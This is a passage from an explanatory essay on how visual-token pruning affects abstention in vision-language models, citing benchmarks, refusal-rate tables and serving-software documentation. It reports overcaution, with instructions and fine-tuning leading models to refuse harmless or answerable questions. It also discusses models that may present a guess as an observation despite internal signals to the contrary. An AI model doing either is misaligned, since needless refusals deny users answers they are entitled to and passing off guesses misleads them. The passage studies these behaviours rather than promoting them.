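Training on altered images instead of pruned ones could teach the model the wrong cue. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) examined a benchmark that creates unanswerable questions by blanking cells in tables. A simple classifier identified these cases with more than 99 percent accuracy from the image alone. A model trained on such examples can learn to refuse whenever it sees a blank cell, which won't help when tokens are pruned, because pruning leaves no blank.

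He and Chen therefore built their own benchmark from unedited photos. When eight open models had to answer directly, they abstained on only 11 percent of the unanswerable questions on average. When asked whether each question was answerable, they correctly labelled 78 percent of the unanswerable ones but also labelled 23 percent of the answerable ones as unanswerable. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the internal states before a direct answer separated the two kinds of question well, with an AUROC of 0.90. Training the model to decide first whether to answer raised the share of correct decisions from 57 to 86 percent.

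This suggests that a pruned model may have a usable signal that its input contains no kettle. But He and Chen's experiments tested the signal on complete photos that lacked the evidence. It can't show whether a selector removed the kettle or the kitchen never had one.

### How instructions and post-training change refusals

A developer could add an instruction to refuse when the image doesn't contain enough evidence. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on three models, using complete images and 900 unanswerable questions. Some questions, for example, rested on a false premise or asked for a subjective judgment. Another model, Qwen3.5, sorted the refusals by the reason given.

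The table gives the share of questions each model refused when the instruction came before the question. The share refused for lack of visual evidence is in brackets.

| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% (8.6%) | 26.6% (18.7%) | 34.7% (24.4%) |
| Refuse if the image lacks evidence | 40.9% (31.7%) | 65.4% (55.2%) | 65.0% (55.8%) |
| Refuse if the request is harmful | 27.1% (16.0%) | 32.9% (19.3%) | 33.1% (23.2%) |
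| Refuse if the request should not be answered | 55.3% (37.3%) | 57.4% (40.8%) | 56.2% (43.9%) |

The reason a model gives for refusing is not a reliable guide to what caused the refusal. The instruction about harm nearly doubled InternVL3-2B's refusals, although the questions were harmless. Refusals citing a lack of evidence made up more than half of the increase, and those citing harm only about a tenth. The wording may explain part of this, since the instruction also asked for a brief explanation and the unmodified prompt did not.

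The position of the instruction also affects how often models refuse. When Suresh and colleagues moved the instruction about evidence to after the question, refusals fell by about 8 points on both InternVL3 models but rose by 15 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so a prompt that works for one model needs to be tested again on another. Across all the instructions, moving them changed whether the model answered or refused on 14 to 24 percent of the questions.

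Post-training had a larger effect. Fine-tuning on example refusals raised the refusal rate to between 88 and 95 percent, even without an instruction to refuse. Many of the new responses were muddled, though, with up to 31 percent on InternVL3-2B combining refusal language with an attempted answer. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate to 89 percent but InternVL3-8B's only from 27 to 31 percent.

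A high refusal rate on questions that are all unanswerable doesn't show that a model can tell them from answerable ones. Suresh and colleagues therefore asked each trained model to describe 176 images, and none refused. This check is easy to pass because a model can always describe something, and it doesn't show whether the model would refuse to read a legible label.

Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, measured that drawback on multiple-choice questions with a "none of the above" option. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B to abstain raised its correct abstentions on unanswerable questions from 55 to 87 percent. Of 5,626 answerable questions, the fine-tuned model no longer answered correctly 140 that the original had got right, and it corrected 33 that the original had got wrong.

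Zhang's own method leaves the model unchanged and replaces its answer with "none of the above" when a small classifier gives the question a low score. With a threshold chosen to lose at most 0.5 percent of the answers on calibration questions, it abstained correctly on 74 percent of the unanswerable questions and lost 8 correct answers. At the classifier's default threshold, it abstained correctly on 92 percent but lost 298 correct answers. A deployer could set a threshold for pruned images in the same way, but the classifier would first need training on pruned inputs. The detection limit would also apply, because the classifier uses the pruned model's output.

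### Telling the model or the user about pruning

The serving system carries out the pruning, so it doesn't need to detect the loss. It has the number of tokens kept and usually the positions of those discarded. It could add a sentence to the prompt saying that the model has received 64 of 576 patches and that small objects may be missing, or show the user a similar notice next to the answer.

The documentation of current serving software doesn't describe either kind of notice. OpenVINO, a toolkit that offers CDPruner for Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, lets developers choose what percentage of visual tokens to remove, from 0 to 99. Its guide, *Visual Token Pruning (CDPruner)*, warns that extremely high pruning may make answers to complex questions worse, but it doesn't suggest passing this warning on. The guide's sample command removes 70 percent of the tokens and uses the prompt "What is on the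 image?", which doesn't mention the removal. The software also has no interface yet for inspecting individual tokens, so developers would have to modify the code to show which regions were missing.

Intel's *gvagenai*, a component for analysing video streams, offers the same setting. Its output can include the generated text, a confidence score, a timestamp and optional performance figures such as token counts, but it has no listed field for the share of tokens removed. The confidence score is also unavailable with greedy decoding, so a program that receives the text may have neither figure to help it decide whether to trust the answer.

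vLLM has a built-in setting for pruning video, which is off unless the operator turns it on. Its documentation doesn't mention a notice to the model or the user either. In Dell Enterprise Hub's *Optimize multimodal deployments with vLLM*, the setting is part of the code for deploying a model, so the person who asks the question may never come across it.

The video method is less drastic than cutting a photo to a ninth of its tokens. *Efficient Video Sampling* (2025) removes patches that barely change from one frame to the next. It reports that removing 75 percent of the tokens cuts the wait for the first word by up to a factor of four, without a loss of accuracy. In vLLM's version, the first frame keeps all its tokens, so the model can still use an unchanging background. But the method compares each frame only with the one before it, so an object that changes very slowly could lose its tokens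 in every later frame, and the model would then describe it as it looked at the start.

#### What a notice could achieve

Telling the model that tokens are missing would probably increase refusals, as instructions did in the experiments with text and with complete images. But it might also make the model refuse questions it could still answer. A general notice would be true even when the kettle's tokens had survived, and the text model with a general instruction refused half of the questions it could have answered. A list of the missing regions would be more specific, but the model would need to connect those regions with the question, which may require training.

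The selector also limits what a notice can contain. With DivPrune, the system can describe the missing regions in the prompt. FastV selects tokens while the model is already processing the prompt, so the system could state the token budget in advance but could describe the missing regions only by starting again or by attaching the description to the finished answer. VisionZip merges some of the discarded tokens, so calling their regions "missing" would be too simple.

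Notifying the user avoids most of these difficulties, because the model doesn't have to be able to use the notice. The system could shade the discarded patches on the photo, and a user who sees the whole stove shaded would have good reason to distrust an answer about it. Shading wouldn't prove that the answer is a guess, since the tokens around a shaded patch may still carry some information about it. The system could instead tell a blind user that it had used a reduced version of the image and offer to answer again with all the tokens.

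The wording of a refusal matters for the same reason. "The photo doesn't show the label" suggests taking another photo, which the system would prune the same way. "The label isn't in the part of the photo that I processed" suggests answering again with more image tokens. A model with no information about pruning has no basis for choosing the second wording.

### False reports and dishonest reports

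A report is false if it doesn't match the photo, and dishonest if the speaker made it despite having information that contradicted it or knowing there was no basis for it. A clerk who summarises a contract from a photocopy without noticing a missing page may give a false summary, but not a dishonest one. If someone had pointed out the missing page, the clerk's claim that "the contract has no such clause" would be misleading at best.

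When a selector removes all of a kettle's tokens and LLaVA-1.5 answers that there is no kettle, the answer is false about the photo, but the model received neither the kettle's tokens nor any sign that something was missing. Its high confidence doesn't change this. Training the model to report its input more faithfully wouldn't necessarily correct the answer, because "no" may already be an accurate report of the kept tokens.

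An invented colour is a harder case. If the model answers "silver" when no kettle tokens remain, its input contains no kettle to describe, and its internal states may reflect that. He and Chen found this kind of gap between internal states and answers when models were given complete photos. They suggest the gap arises because training mostly rewards models for answering. The gap alone doesn't establish dishonesty, because a signal that a classifier can read from a model's states is not the same as a belief that the model chooses to hide.

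Researchers could ask the same pruned model what colour the kettle is and, in a separate conversation with the same kept tokens, whether the image contains a kettle. If it answered "silver" to the first question and "no" to the second, the colour would conflict with its own answer about whether the kettle is there. A "yes" to the second question would make "silver" look more like an ordinary false inference from the kitchen. Researchers could then repeat the test with a notice about the missing regions to see whether the model still presents a guess as an observation.

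The operator, unlike the model, chose the budget and can find out which tokens the selector removed. If a company removes 70 percent of the visual tokens and tells customers that the model examined the whole photo, that statement is misleading even if the model's answers are honest.
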